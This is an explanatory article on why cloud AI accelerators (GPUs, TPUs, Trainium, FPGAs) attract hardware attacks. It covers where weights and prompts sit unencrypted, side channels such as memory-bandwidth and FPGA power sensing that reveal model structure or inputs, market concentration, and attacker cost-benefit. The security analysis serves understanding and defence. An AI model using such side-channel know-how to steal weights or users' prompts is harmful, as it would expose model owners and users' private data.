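# Neural accelerators in cloud AI services as targets of hardware attacks

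## Cloud AI services, the chips they run on, and the argument to be tested

Machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS) is the sale of access to AI models, or to managed machines for running them, over a network. Most people who use a large model do so this way and never hold a copy. The model is a very long list of learned numbers, called weights, held in a data centre on neural accelerators, which are processors used mainly for neural-network arithmetic. Some of these are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Others are custom accelerators designed only for neural networks, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Hardware-security researchers regard all of them as high-value targets for hardware attacks, which exploit how a chip physically behaves or how it shares its parts among users, and not only mistakes in software.

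### Three ways to buy the service

In the simplest service, the customer sends text to the provider's own model and gets text back, without running any code on the provider's machines. The provider owns the weights and may own the data centre or rent space in someone else's.

With a managed endpoint, such as one on Amazon SageMaker, the customer brings the model, and the provider keeps the machines running and supplies a network address for sending requests. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2021) notes that companies with trained models have good reason to host them in the cloud, but then depend on the cloud provider to keep the models' weights and layer dimensions secret.

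The third form is plain rental. Google Cloud, for instance, offers virtual machines with NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The tenant (the customer whose work runs on the machine) can run any program on them, including one written to spy on neighbouring tenants.

Papers on hardware attacks often use the term "MLaaS" without specifying the form of service, though the form affects what an attacker can measure. *DeepTheft* (2023) sets its attack in MLaaS and recovers a model's structure from readings of power use and CPU frequency. Someone who only calls a model over the network can't see these readings, so the attacker must have software on the same machine, which usually means a tenant or an insider.

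### The path of one request

Before the first question arrives, the weights are already in place. The host (the server, with its CPU, memory and operating system, to which the accelerators are attached) has read them from storage, decrypted them if the storage was encrypted, and copied them into the accelerators' memory. They stay there for as long as the service runs. A question typed into a chat window then goes through these steps:

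1. The user's device encrypts the question with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. Network operators along the way see only ciphertext.
2. In many services a load balancer at the provider's edge ends the TLS connection, and from there the provider's software can read the text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a description of the company's own AI cloud, treats this as a weakness, because it is hard to establish what such a load balancer does with user data while engineers are debugging it. A provider may encrypt the text again for the trip across the data centre.
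3. CPUs prepare the input. They add any earlier conversation or retrieved documents and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words with a number for each. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) puts this work, along with the gateway and the streaming of the answer, on CPU servers and leaves the main model to GPU nodes. The text lies unencrypted in memory throughout.
4. On the host, the driver (the software that controls the accelerator) arranges for the token numbers to cross into accelerator memory. They usually travel over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a server and its add-in devices, and ordinarily nothing encrypts them on the way. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists this traffic as an attack surface for anyone with physical access to the GPU.
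5. The accelerator pulls weights from its memory, multiplies them with the numbers that represent the request, and produces one new token. It also stores intermediate results for every token so far, the KV cache (for "keys and values"), so that it need not compute them again. All of this is in the clear.
6. The accelerator repeats the previous step for each further token, and the KV cache grows.
7. The host turns the token numbers back into text, and the provider's edge encrypts the text with TLS and sends it to the user.

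So encryption protects data at the two ends of the trip and, if the provider chooses, in parts of the middle, but not where the data is processed. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) explains that data at rest on a disk and data in transit on a network can stay encrypted, but data in use has to be readable by the computer that works on it. In an ordinary hosted service, this leaves several parties with access. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the company that supplies the infrastructure can read anything in host memory.

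Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them and return an encrypted result. In *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's system, the security firm Trail of Bits judges homomorphic encryption still too slow for cloud-scale machine learning, and cites Apple's statement that data-centre AI hardware needs the user's request unencrypted. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) leaves encrypted computation out of its threat model for the same reason.

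The practical alternative is confidential computing, which runs work in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not meant to read. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts, so that the operating system and the cloud operator outside it cannot read the contents. Fewer parties can then see plain data, but the arithmetic units still work on it. In Anthropic's design, a small trusted program decrypts each request and passes it to the accelerator. Some components must have access to readable weights, prompts, responses or KV cache, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires all such components to sit inside the protected boundary.

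### What an accelerator consists of

Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, so the core of an accelerator is a set of matrix units that do many multiplications at once. Google's first TPU had a single grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, 65,536 in all, working in step. Current chips have much more arithmetic capacity.

A small, fast on-chip memory surrounds the matrix units. Google's TPU 8i, a 2026 chip for running trained models, has 384 megabytes of it, compared with 288 gigabytes of main memory. A large model is far too big for the on-chip memory, so the chip loads the weights in blocks, or tiles, using each tile and then fetching the next. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the size and timing of these loads depend on the dimensions of the layer being processed. An observer who sees only how busy the memory connection is can therefore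 learn something about the model, even when all the data crossing it is encrypted.

Main memory comes in two kinds. Workstation GPUs generally use GDDR, which consists of separate memory chips on the circuit board beside the processor. Large data-centre chips use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacks of memory in the same package as the processor. The placement affects security as well as speed. Lee, Ashok and colleagues at MIT and Boston University note in their 2024 review, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, that an attacker who can probe the wires between a chip and separate memory can read and alter the data they carry. Memory inside the package has no exposed bus to probe, so some researchers count HBM as part of the trusted chip.

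Large models also run on several accelerators at once, so their data crosses the links between chips. NVIDIA connects 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack, each with 3 terabytes per second of link bandwidth.

The remaining parts are software. Firmware runs on small control processors in the accelerator, starts the chip, and manages its power and memory. The driver runs on the host and tells the accelerator what to do. An accelerator can also fetch data from host memory without the CPU's help, so the host has a unit called the IOMMU that limits which parts of that memory an attached device can reach. The IOMMU does not protect the accelerator from a hostile host, which is a real gap because the host supplies everything the accelerator works on. Lee and colleagues concede at the start of their review that an attacker with full control of the host can potentially take the data there, without the elaborate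 accelerator attacks that the rest of the article describes.

GPUs, custom accelerators and FPGAs differ mainly in how much a customer can change. A GPU runs whatever program the customer writes, on thousands of small general-purpose arithmetic units alongside the matrix units. A custom accelerator has more of its behaviour fixed in circuitry and runs a schedule that a compiler worked out in advance. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) implements whatever circuit design the customer loads. Amazon and other cloud companies rent out FPGAs, and some researchers use them to run neural networks. An attacker can add a sensor circuit to a rented FPGA, but not to a rented GPU or TPU. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, the attacker uses a timing circuit on the shared chip to sense power use and works out from the readings what images another customer's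 network is processing.

### Why a CPU does not suffice

Neural networks can run on ordinary CPUs, but slowly. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the processor has to read nearly all 70 gigabytes from memory to produce one token for a single request, so the time per token cannot be shorter than about 70 gigabytes divided by the memory bandwidth.

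NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of HBM for the Rubin GPU, enough to hold the whole model on one chip, and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. AMD gives a theoretical maximum of 1,638.4 gigabytes per second for one socket of its EPYC 9006 server CPUs and 844.8 for Intel's Xeon 6. AMD competes with Intel, but its Xeon 6 figure matches the one calculated from memory channels and speeds. Supermicro's *CPU Information* gives 614.4 gigabytes per second for the previous EPYC generation.

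| Processor | Peak memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read 70 GB | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 19,200 | 3.6 ms | 274 |
| AMD EPYC 9006 CPU | 1,638.4 | 42.7 ms | 23 |
| Intel Xeon 6 CPU | 844.8 | 82.9 ms | 12 |
| AMD EPYC 9005 CPU | 614.4 | 113.9 ms | 9 |

The GPU is about 12 times faster than the newest CPU and 31 times faster than the one before it. The comparison with the older CPU probably better reflects what data centres have installed, since TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* reports that the top EPYC 9006 model is targeted for launch in late 2026.

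At twenty-three tokens a second, a CPU generates text faster than most people read, which would be enough for a single patient user. It is impractical for a large service because of the number of users. A provider handles requests in batches, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch. One token takes about 140 billion operations (a multiplication and an addition for each weight). NVIDIA lists 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for dense arithmetic on a Rubin GPU, at which rate one token takes 8 microseconds. In the 3.6 milliseconds the GPU needs to read the weights, it could in principle do the arithmetic for some 450 requests. In practice the number is lower, because every request has its own KV cache, which, as Jon Peddie Research notes, must also be read from memory to generate tokens. A CPU reads the weights more slowly and has far less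 arithmetic capacity to spare, so it can serve far fewer requests with each read.

AMD, which sells both kinds of chip, ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on CPUs in its own tests and assigned frontier models to GPUs. Cloud AI services could thus run without accelerators, but at greater cost, and they depend on accelerators most for the largest models. Batching also affects security, because one chip's memory can hold the prompts of many unrelated users at the same time.

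### The argument in five premises

Researchers rarely set out in full why accelerators should attract attackers. They tend to compress it into an opening paragraph. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, for example, observe that engineers designed this hardware for performance and not for security, that MLaaS and similar products bring in billions of dollars, and that most security research has looked elsewhere. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* goes further and describes attackers as already exploiting GPUs and TPUs, but the support it offers consists of academic work and not of incidents. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

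1. Cloud AI runs on a few accelerator designs held by a few operators.
2. Valuable things sit on those chips in usable form.
3. Attackers can reach a position from which they can observe or disturb the chips.
4. From there the chips leak enough, or attackers can alter them enough, to matter, despite present protections.
5. For some attackers this is a better route than the others.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Concentration alone shows only that a successful attack would have wide effects, and it also helps defenders, since a few operators with large budgets can guard a few sites well. The path of a request partly supports the second premise, because weights and prompts are present on the chip in readable form. However, an attacker may not be able to use what he obtains, since a single tile of weights is only a fragment of a model.

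An attacker's access to the chip depends on the type of cloud service. A tenant who rents a GPU can run their own code on it, but a customer who only sends queries to someone else's model cannot. Neither can attach a probe to the circuit board.

The size of a model makes it harder to steal through leakage. Older research targeted cryptographic keys of 128 or 256 bits, while the 70-gigabyte model above is about two billion times as long as a 256-bit key. Lee and colleagues add that thousands of operations run at once and blend into one signal, and that accelerators mostly avoid the data-dependent branches that make timing revealing on other processors. Many attacks therefore target a model's architecture rather than its weights. Losing the architecture harms the model's owner, but much less than losing the weights would.

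The last premise compares hardware attacks with an attacker's other options, a comparison the hardware literature seldom makes. An attacker who can steal a password, bribe an employee or query the model at length needs a reason to analyze its power consumption instead. To show that model theft is more than a theoretical worry, Mohammadi and colleagues cite the suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models. They note that no one has confirmed this suspicion, and it did not concern a hardware attack.

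Much of the evidence for the third and fourth premises has to be extrapolated from setups that differ, to varying degrees, from cloud AI services. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, begin by discussing cloud inference services and confidential customer data, but they ran their experiment on a small FPGA development board at 100 megahertz, with six image-recognition networks and a traffic counter that they had added to the accelerator design themselves. That is a reasonable way to show that a leak exists in principle, but the setup is very different from a rack of 72 GPUs serving a language model to thousands of people.

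## How far cloud inference depends on a few chip designs

The first premise is that cloud AI runs on a few accelerator designs, in machines owned by a few companies. A service that does inference (running a trained model to answer requests) may depend on the chip design, the company that owns the machines, and the software that adapts its model to the chip. How much a hardware flaw could harm the service depends largely on how quickly the service could change each of these.

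### From Google's TPU to OpenAI's Jalapeño

Google began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015 and opened them to outside customers in 2018. Amazon announced its first Trainium chip in 2020. Microsoft and Meta announced their own designs, Maia and MTIA, in 2023.

The newest TPU available to most customers in late 2026 was Ironwood (TPU v7), which Google connects in pods of 9,216 chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Amazon is on its third generation of Trainium. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports that the company plans to put the fourth into service in the second half of 2027. Many companies use Trainium without renting a chip, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling models over a network. Amazon says that 80% of the Fortune 100 use Trainium this way, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *AWS自研新晶片效能增10倍 2年內部署200萬顆輝達GPU*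 (2026). That figure counts any use at all, so it doesn't show how much of their work runs on Trainium.

Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA are produced in far smaller numbers than Google's and Amazon's chips, according to the research group Epoch AI, which leaves both out of its estimates of who owns AI computing power. Most of the accelerators in Microsoft's and Meta's data centres must therefore be other companies' designs. Google is the exception among the big owners. It held more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

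In June 2026, OpenAI announced its own chip, Jalapeño. It designed the chip with Broadcom, a company that helps others turn chip designs into silicon, and planned to first deploy it at the end of the year (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom*). OpenAI still runs mostly on NVIDIA chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reported that at least one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, was running on hardware from a smaller maker, Cerebras.

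Anthropic has spread its work across the widest range of chips. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic leases TPUs, and lists Trainium among four kinds of chip that the company uses. NVIDIA's systems came later. NVIDIA (2025) announced in November 2025 that Anthropic would run on them for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of capacity.

### How concentrated the designs are

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each chip designer ships. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used in 2023 and 2024. Hindustan Times gives these estimates for April to June 2026:

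| Designer | Share of AI computing power shipped | Main AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 62.5% | Blackwell and other GPUs |
| Google | 25.4% | TPU |
| Amazon | 4.6% | Trainium |
| AMD | 4.1% | Instinct GPUs |
| Huawei | 3.2% | Ascend |

NVIDIA and Google together account for almost 88%. The exact percentages are uncertain because most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The Trainium estimate is the weakest because it rests on indirect evidence. The shares also change quickly. TPU shipments through Broadcom doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

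Other counts put NVIDIA higher. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives it about 70% of the AI chip market, and Hindustan Times cites a New York Times estimate of about 90% of the chips in big AI projects. Revenue also makes NVIDIA look more dominant, but it understates the TPU's share because Google pays Broadcom a supplier's price for TPUs and uses many of them itself. NVIDIA's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, while Broadcom's most recent quarterly revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion.

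For hardware flaws, share by chip design is a better measure than share by company, since NVIDIA sells several generations at once. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares chips by how many requests they could serve for AI agents, programs in which a model works through a long task in many steps. A Russian account of the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the breakdown for all AI chips sold up to mid-2026. NVIDIA's B300 and GB300 provide about 47% of this capacity and the B200 and GB200 another 26%, so the Blackwell generation has 73% in total, compared with 50% when measured by peak arithmetic. TPU v7 provides about 14% of the inference capacity.

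The gap between 73% and 50% comes from the workload Epoch assumes. It has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request, which favours chips with large, fast memories and good links to neighbouring chips. Blackwell's lead would probably be smaller for short chats. The index also estimates potential capacity, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput.

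These figures cover chips sold around the world, including those used for training, so they do not show what a particular service runs on. Epoch AI also thinks the leading laboratories probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Still, a large service that runs on neither NVIDIA GPUs nor TPUs would be unusual.

### Changing the operator

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA's more recent sales suggest that ownership may be starting to spread. Hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Growth rates reported by Tom's Hardware imply that their share was about 69% a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds and other businesses bought the rest. These sales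 exclude the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

A customer who only calls a model over the network can sometimes switch operators within days. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives eligible customers early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber through both its own service and Amazon Bedrock. To switch, the customer has to open another account and change an address in a program. But switching may not avoid a flawed chip, because both operators may use the same design.

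A tenant who rents NVIDIA GPUs can take the same software to another cloud that has them, but finding available machines is harder. 聯合新聞網 reports that Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, says GPU customers most often ask him whether Amazon can supply more computing power. A very large tenant must also consider its contracts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its capacity on long terms.

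Customers who leave a cloud operator that uses custom accelerators usually have to switch chip designs too. Amazon rents out Trainium through its own cloud, so a customer who leaves Amazon has to move the model to another kind of chip. TPUs used to be tied to Google in the same way, but Epoch AI dates the first TPU sales to outside customers, including Anthropic, to 2026.

A company that designs its own chip may still need someone else's data centre. Only OpenAI will use the Jalapeño chip, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*. But The Decoder reports that Broadcom wanted Microsoft to guarantee that it would buy 40% of the chips in the first phase. Under those terms, Microsoft would own many of the machines even though OpenAI controlled the chip's design.

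### Changing the software

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which relies on software specific to the chip. This software includes kernels, small routines that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, as fast as the hardware allows. NVIDIA's GPUs use CUDA for this layer, and AMD's use ROCm. AMD acknowledges that the two are not directly interchangeable, although it offers a program that translates some CUDA code. Amazon says that PyTorch runs on its Trainium chips "without modification", but Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, calls moving AI work away from NVIDIA slow and costly.

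Both claims can be true, because a model may run on a new chip long before it runs well. OpenAI's work on its Jalapeño chip provides a rare measurement of the difference. One routine for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, at first reached 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit. About 40 hours later, after engineers had worked on it with the company's own AI models, it reached 88.94%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). The untuned routine would have needed about 287 times as many chips to do the same work.

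The episode also suggests that software ties models to chips less firmly than it once did, since 40 hours is very little time for such an improvement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* reports that OpenAI's engineers also got two outside models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, running on Jalapeño within two months of the first samples. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and most teams would probably take longer, because few customers have its engineers, its unreleased models or a chip they designed themselves.

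A working service also needs more than fast kernels. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes serving AI agents as a whole-system problem. Software has to send each conversation to a machine that already holds the relevant part of its KV cache, move caches between machines, and shift them to slower memory when the HBM is full. An operator that changes chips may have to adapt and retest much of this software before sending full traffic to the new machines.

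### Changing the chips

Designing a replacement is too slow to help in an emergency. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says a chip design usually takes 18 months to two years. The Jalapeño chip took nine months from the first circuit code to sending the design to the factory. Manufacturing, testing and installation take additional time. OpenAI's plan for 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators runs from the second half of 2026 to the end of 2029, according to HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips*.

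Buying another existing design is quicker, if any are available. China has been forced to switch on a national scale by US export controls and pressure from Beijing to buy domestic chips. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese accelerator market fell from 66% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and was heading for 8% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Another count in the same article puts the 2025 share at 55%, so the pace is uncertain. This shift over about two years was in new purchases, and it did not remove the 2.2 million NVIDIA chips that reached China in 2025. Tom's Hardware doubts whether domestic makers can supply enough replacements.

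### Why one flaw reaches many services

All chips of a given design are made from the same circuit plans, so a mistake in the plans is present in every chip. An attacker can rent or buy one, study it for as long as necessary, and then look for the same weakness in others. In a November 2025 announcement, NVIDIA named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI as customers or partners for its systems. A serious flaw in NVIDIA's Blackwell design would concern most of the well-known AI services at the same time.

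A flaw in a widely used chip design would not expose all cloud services equally. If an attack requires a program on the same chip as the victim's, an operator that never lets two customers share a chip faces little risk from it. Chips in the same product family can also differ in the component an attack targets. For example, the workstation and large data-centre versions of Blackwell use different kinds of memory, and a weakness in one kind may be absent from the other.

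However, chips with different names have more in common than their market shares suggest. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures chips for all five hyperscalers that Tom's Hardware covers, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips. Broadcom works on both the TPU and Jalapeño. TechCentral reports that Broadcom and Marvell supply Meta, Amazon and Google with design services and intellectual property, which can include ready-made circuit blocks. SK Hynix makes HBM for NVIDIA and also supplies memory to Broadcom. An error in a shared block or a weakness in a type of memory could therefore appear in rival accelerators. Rival chips may also come to share the technology that links them, because Amazon's Trainium4 is to support NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*.

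### Why a flaw in silicon can outlast its patches

An operator can fix a mistake in a driver or firmware by installing a new version. It cannot fix a flaw in a chip's circuits this way, but it can stop using the faulty part, add checks around it, or keep customers who do not trust each other on separate chips. The flaw remains, and someone may later find another way to exploit it.

CPUs had a similar problem with Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018. The flaws came from the way processors carry out instructions before knowing whether they will need them. Software makers issued patches that slowed some programs, researchers kept finding variants, and the affected processors remained in use for years.

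AI accelerators last for several years, according to Epoch AI, but their share of total AI computing power soon falls as new chips are added. That total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, chips already sold would provide 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would make the older chips' share shrink faster.

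That calculation assumes the manufacturer stops selling the flawed design on the day someone finds the flaw. The manufacturer would more likely keep shipping it with a software workaround until a corrected version was ready. If the correction took nine months to design, as Jalapeño did, the world's stock would about double in the meantime, and many of the new chips could have the same defect. A small revision should take less time. OpenAI produced a second version of Jalapeño in the same year as the first, though its reported benefit was efficiency, not security.

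### What a slowdown costs across a fleet

Workarounds often slow a chip down. Suppose an operator has 10,000 accelerators, all fully busy, and a new protection makes each of them do 10% less work per hour. The fleet now does the work of 9,000. To restore its original capacity, the operator needs 10,000 divided by 0.9, or about 11,100 chips, an increase of 11% because the additional chips are slower too.

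The extra cost rises faster than the slowdown. A 5% loss requires about 530 more chips, a 10% loss 1,110 and a 25% loss 3,330. Epoch AI puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 1,110 chips cost about $33 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. An operator that has idle machines at most hours would pay less, because the loss would affect it only at peak times.

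The effect of a protection also depends on which resource it uses. One that takes a tenth of the memory bandwidth would slow token generation by about a tenth but might hardly affect the processing of a long prompt. One that reserves memory capacity, such as some forms of error-correcting code (extra stored bits that let memory detect or repair errors), leaves less room for KV caches and so reduces the number of users per chip.

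The industry as a whole could bear a 10% slowdown. If every Blackwell chip lost a tenth of its speed, the world would lose about 7% of its capacity for serving agents, by Epoch's measure. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, so 7% is less than three weeks of growth at that rate, although Epoch expects growth to slow. Switching the chips off would remove nearly three quarters of the capacity at once. Operators would therefore be under great pressure to keep running a flawed design, even with an imperfect workaround.

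### Does spreading work over several chips remove the dependence?

Large laboratories can avoid much of this risk by using more than one chip design. Anthropic uses four kinds of chip, OpenAI is adding its own to NVIDIA's, and Amazon plans to install two million more NVIDIA GPUs over two years while it expands Trainium, as Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent*. If one design turned out to be unsafe, a company of this size could move work to another. The first premise is therefore weaker for these laboratories than market shares alone would suggest.

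But a company that owns several kinds of chip may still run a given model on only one of them. The version that serves customers uses kernels, number formats and batch sizes chosen for particular hardware. Unless engineers keep a second version ready, switching chips begins with the porting work described above. The second kind of chip must also have spare capacity. If a laboratory divides its traffic equally between two designs and both are fully busy, losing one halves the traffic it can serve, however good its software is.

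Some systems that use two chip designs depend on both. Amazon's Trn3SR system uses a Trainium3 chip to process the user's input and a newer chip, Trainium3SR, to generate the answer. Hardwareluxx reports that, according to Amazon, its Ergo model produces up to 2,200 tokens a second this way and more than 400 on Trainium3 alone. If Trainium3SR had to be taken out of service, Ergo could keep running on Trainium3 at perhaps a fifth of the speed, but a fault in Trainium3 would stop both modes.

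Spreading the work across several chip designs also protects availability more than secrecy. A laboratory that serves the same model on four kinds of chip puts a usable copy of the weights on each. An attacker must disrupt all four to interrupt the whole service, but needs to compromise only one to steal the weights, and can choose the weakest.

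## What the chips hold and what it is worth to an attacker

The second premise is that valuable things sit on accelerators in usable form. Whether they make a chip a high-value target depends on who is attacking it. A chip is a high-value target for a particular attacker if the likely gain exceeds the cost:

pV − C > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to that attacker, and C is the cost of trying, including equipment, skilled labour, access to the machine and the risk of arrest. A $2 million attack on a target worth $100 million pays if it succeeds more than 2% of the time. If the target is worth only $1 million, the attack loses money even if it always succeeds.

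V is the attacker's gain, which can differ greatly from the owner's loss. For example, weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce are useless to someone without machines to run them on. The expression also assumes that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, while many attacks yield only part of the data. An attacker who obtains a tenth of the prompts on a chip may gain roughly a tenth of their total value, but a tenth of the weights is worth almost nothing.

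Five assets could attract an attacker: the model's weights, users' prompts and the outputs, the correctness of those outputs, the chips' computing capacity, and access to the host machine.

### Weights

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights stay in the accelerator's memory, unencrypted and unchanged, for the whole deployment. An attacker who misses part of them can come back for the rest. Common software such as PyTorch also places the weights in large continuous blocks, in the order it loads and uses them. Jain and colleagues argue that this regularity lets an attacker work out the layers and the shapes of their matrices from a raw copy of the memory. They are proposing a defence that scrambles the layout, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

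Training costs give a first idea of what the weights are worth. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million, though the estimate relies on vague public statements by the company. Whoever steals a finished model also benefits from the experiments that led to it, including the failed ones, and the final training run is only a small part of the total cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of the models it released. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI cites.

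A thief would rarely gain that much. Jain and colleagues write that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost, but this holds only for a competitor with spare accelerators, which would also have to hide where the model came from. Most companies that want to use a good model can pay for access. Governments, and developers who are behind the leaders, have more to gain, because they could study the model, use it to train their own, or run it without the owner watching.

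### The size of a model and the size of a key

Weights are hard to steal through leakage mainly because there are so many of them. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example contains 70 × 10⁹ × 8, or about 5.6 × 10¹¹, bits. A leak of 256 bits can give an attacker a whole 256-bit cryptographic key and everything it protects, but only 32 of the model's 70 billion weights.

An attacker does not need the whole key. If a leak reveals 216 of the 256 bits, a computer can try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities for the other 40 and test each against a piece of encrypted text. An attacker cannot recover billions of missing weights this way because there are far too many combinations to try.

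The table shows how long an error-free leak would take to deliver each kind of secret. The rates are only illustrative. The prompt has 1,000 tokens, each of which takes 17 bits to encode because the vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens.

| Leakage rate | 256-bit key | 1,000-token prompt | 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4.3 minutes | 4.7 hours | 17,700 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds | 17 seconds | 17.7 years |
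| 1 million bits per second | 0.26 milliseconds | 17 milliseconds | 6.5 days |

An attack that compromises a key may reveal almost nothing of a model. But a thief can use an imperfect copy of a model, whereas a key with one wrong bit does not work at all. Small random errors in the weights usually make little difference to a network's performance, according to Lee and colleagues, although an error in a critical bit can do serious damage.

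The model's size also protects it only against slow leaks. An attacker who could read accelerator memory directly at 10 gigabytes per second would copy the 70 gigabytes in seven seconds. If the operator had spread the model over several chips, the attacker would have to read all of them.

### What the architecture is worth without the weights

A few thousand bits can probably describe a language model's architecture (the number, type and dimensions of its layers), because the layers mostly repeat the same pattern. This makes the architecture a much smaller secret than the weights, closer in size to a key.

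A rival could use the architecture to build a similar model with fewer experiments. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. If so, companies that are catching up should spend a larger share of their research computing budgets on final training runs rather than exploration. The Chinese company MiniMax fits this prediction, having spent 22.6% on final runs, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. But Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent only 12.3%, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion.

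A model's architecture is only part of what makes it work. A rival would also need the training data and method, which an accelerator that answers requests does not hold. Still, knowing the architecture could be valuable because research budgets are large. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs. If knowing a leading developer's architecture saved a rival 1% of a budget that size, it would be worth $45 million.

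Attackers can also use the architecture to prepare further attacks. Lee and colleagues explain that methods for recovering weights from power consumption assume the attacker already knows the architecture. Knowing the architecture can also help with model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries to a model and trains a substitute on the answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that attackers can use such substitutes to infer sensitive data or prepare targeted attacks. A substitute with the same structure as the original should be a better stand-in. An attacker could search it in private for inputs that produce wrong answers, then try those on the real service.

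None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish both the architecture and the weights. An operator that serves an unmodified open model has neither to keep secret, but its users' prompts are as private as those sent to any other model.

### Prompts and outputs

A prompt, held as token numbers and KV cache, may stay on the accelerator for only a few seconds, or longer if the operator keeps the cache for the next turn. As the table shows, the text itself is far smaller than the weights, so a leak too slow to steal a model could still reveal a conversation if the data stayed in memory long enough.

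Sometimes an attacker needs only a few bits. Lee and colleagues note that attackers often want the class of an input rather than its exact content. If a network sorts medical scans by disease, the class is the patient's diagnosis.

An attacker may find it harder to locate a useful prompt than to read it, because most requests in a batch are worthless to a stranger. Someone spying on a particular law firm must know which machine is handling the firm's questions and which requests in the batch belong to it. A criminal looking for passwords pasted into chats can take whatever turns up. Each prompt is worth little on average, but one working attack can collect many.

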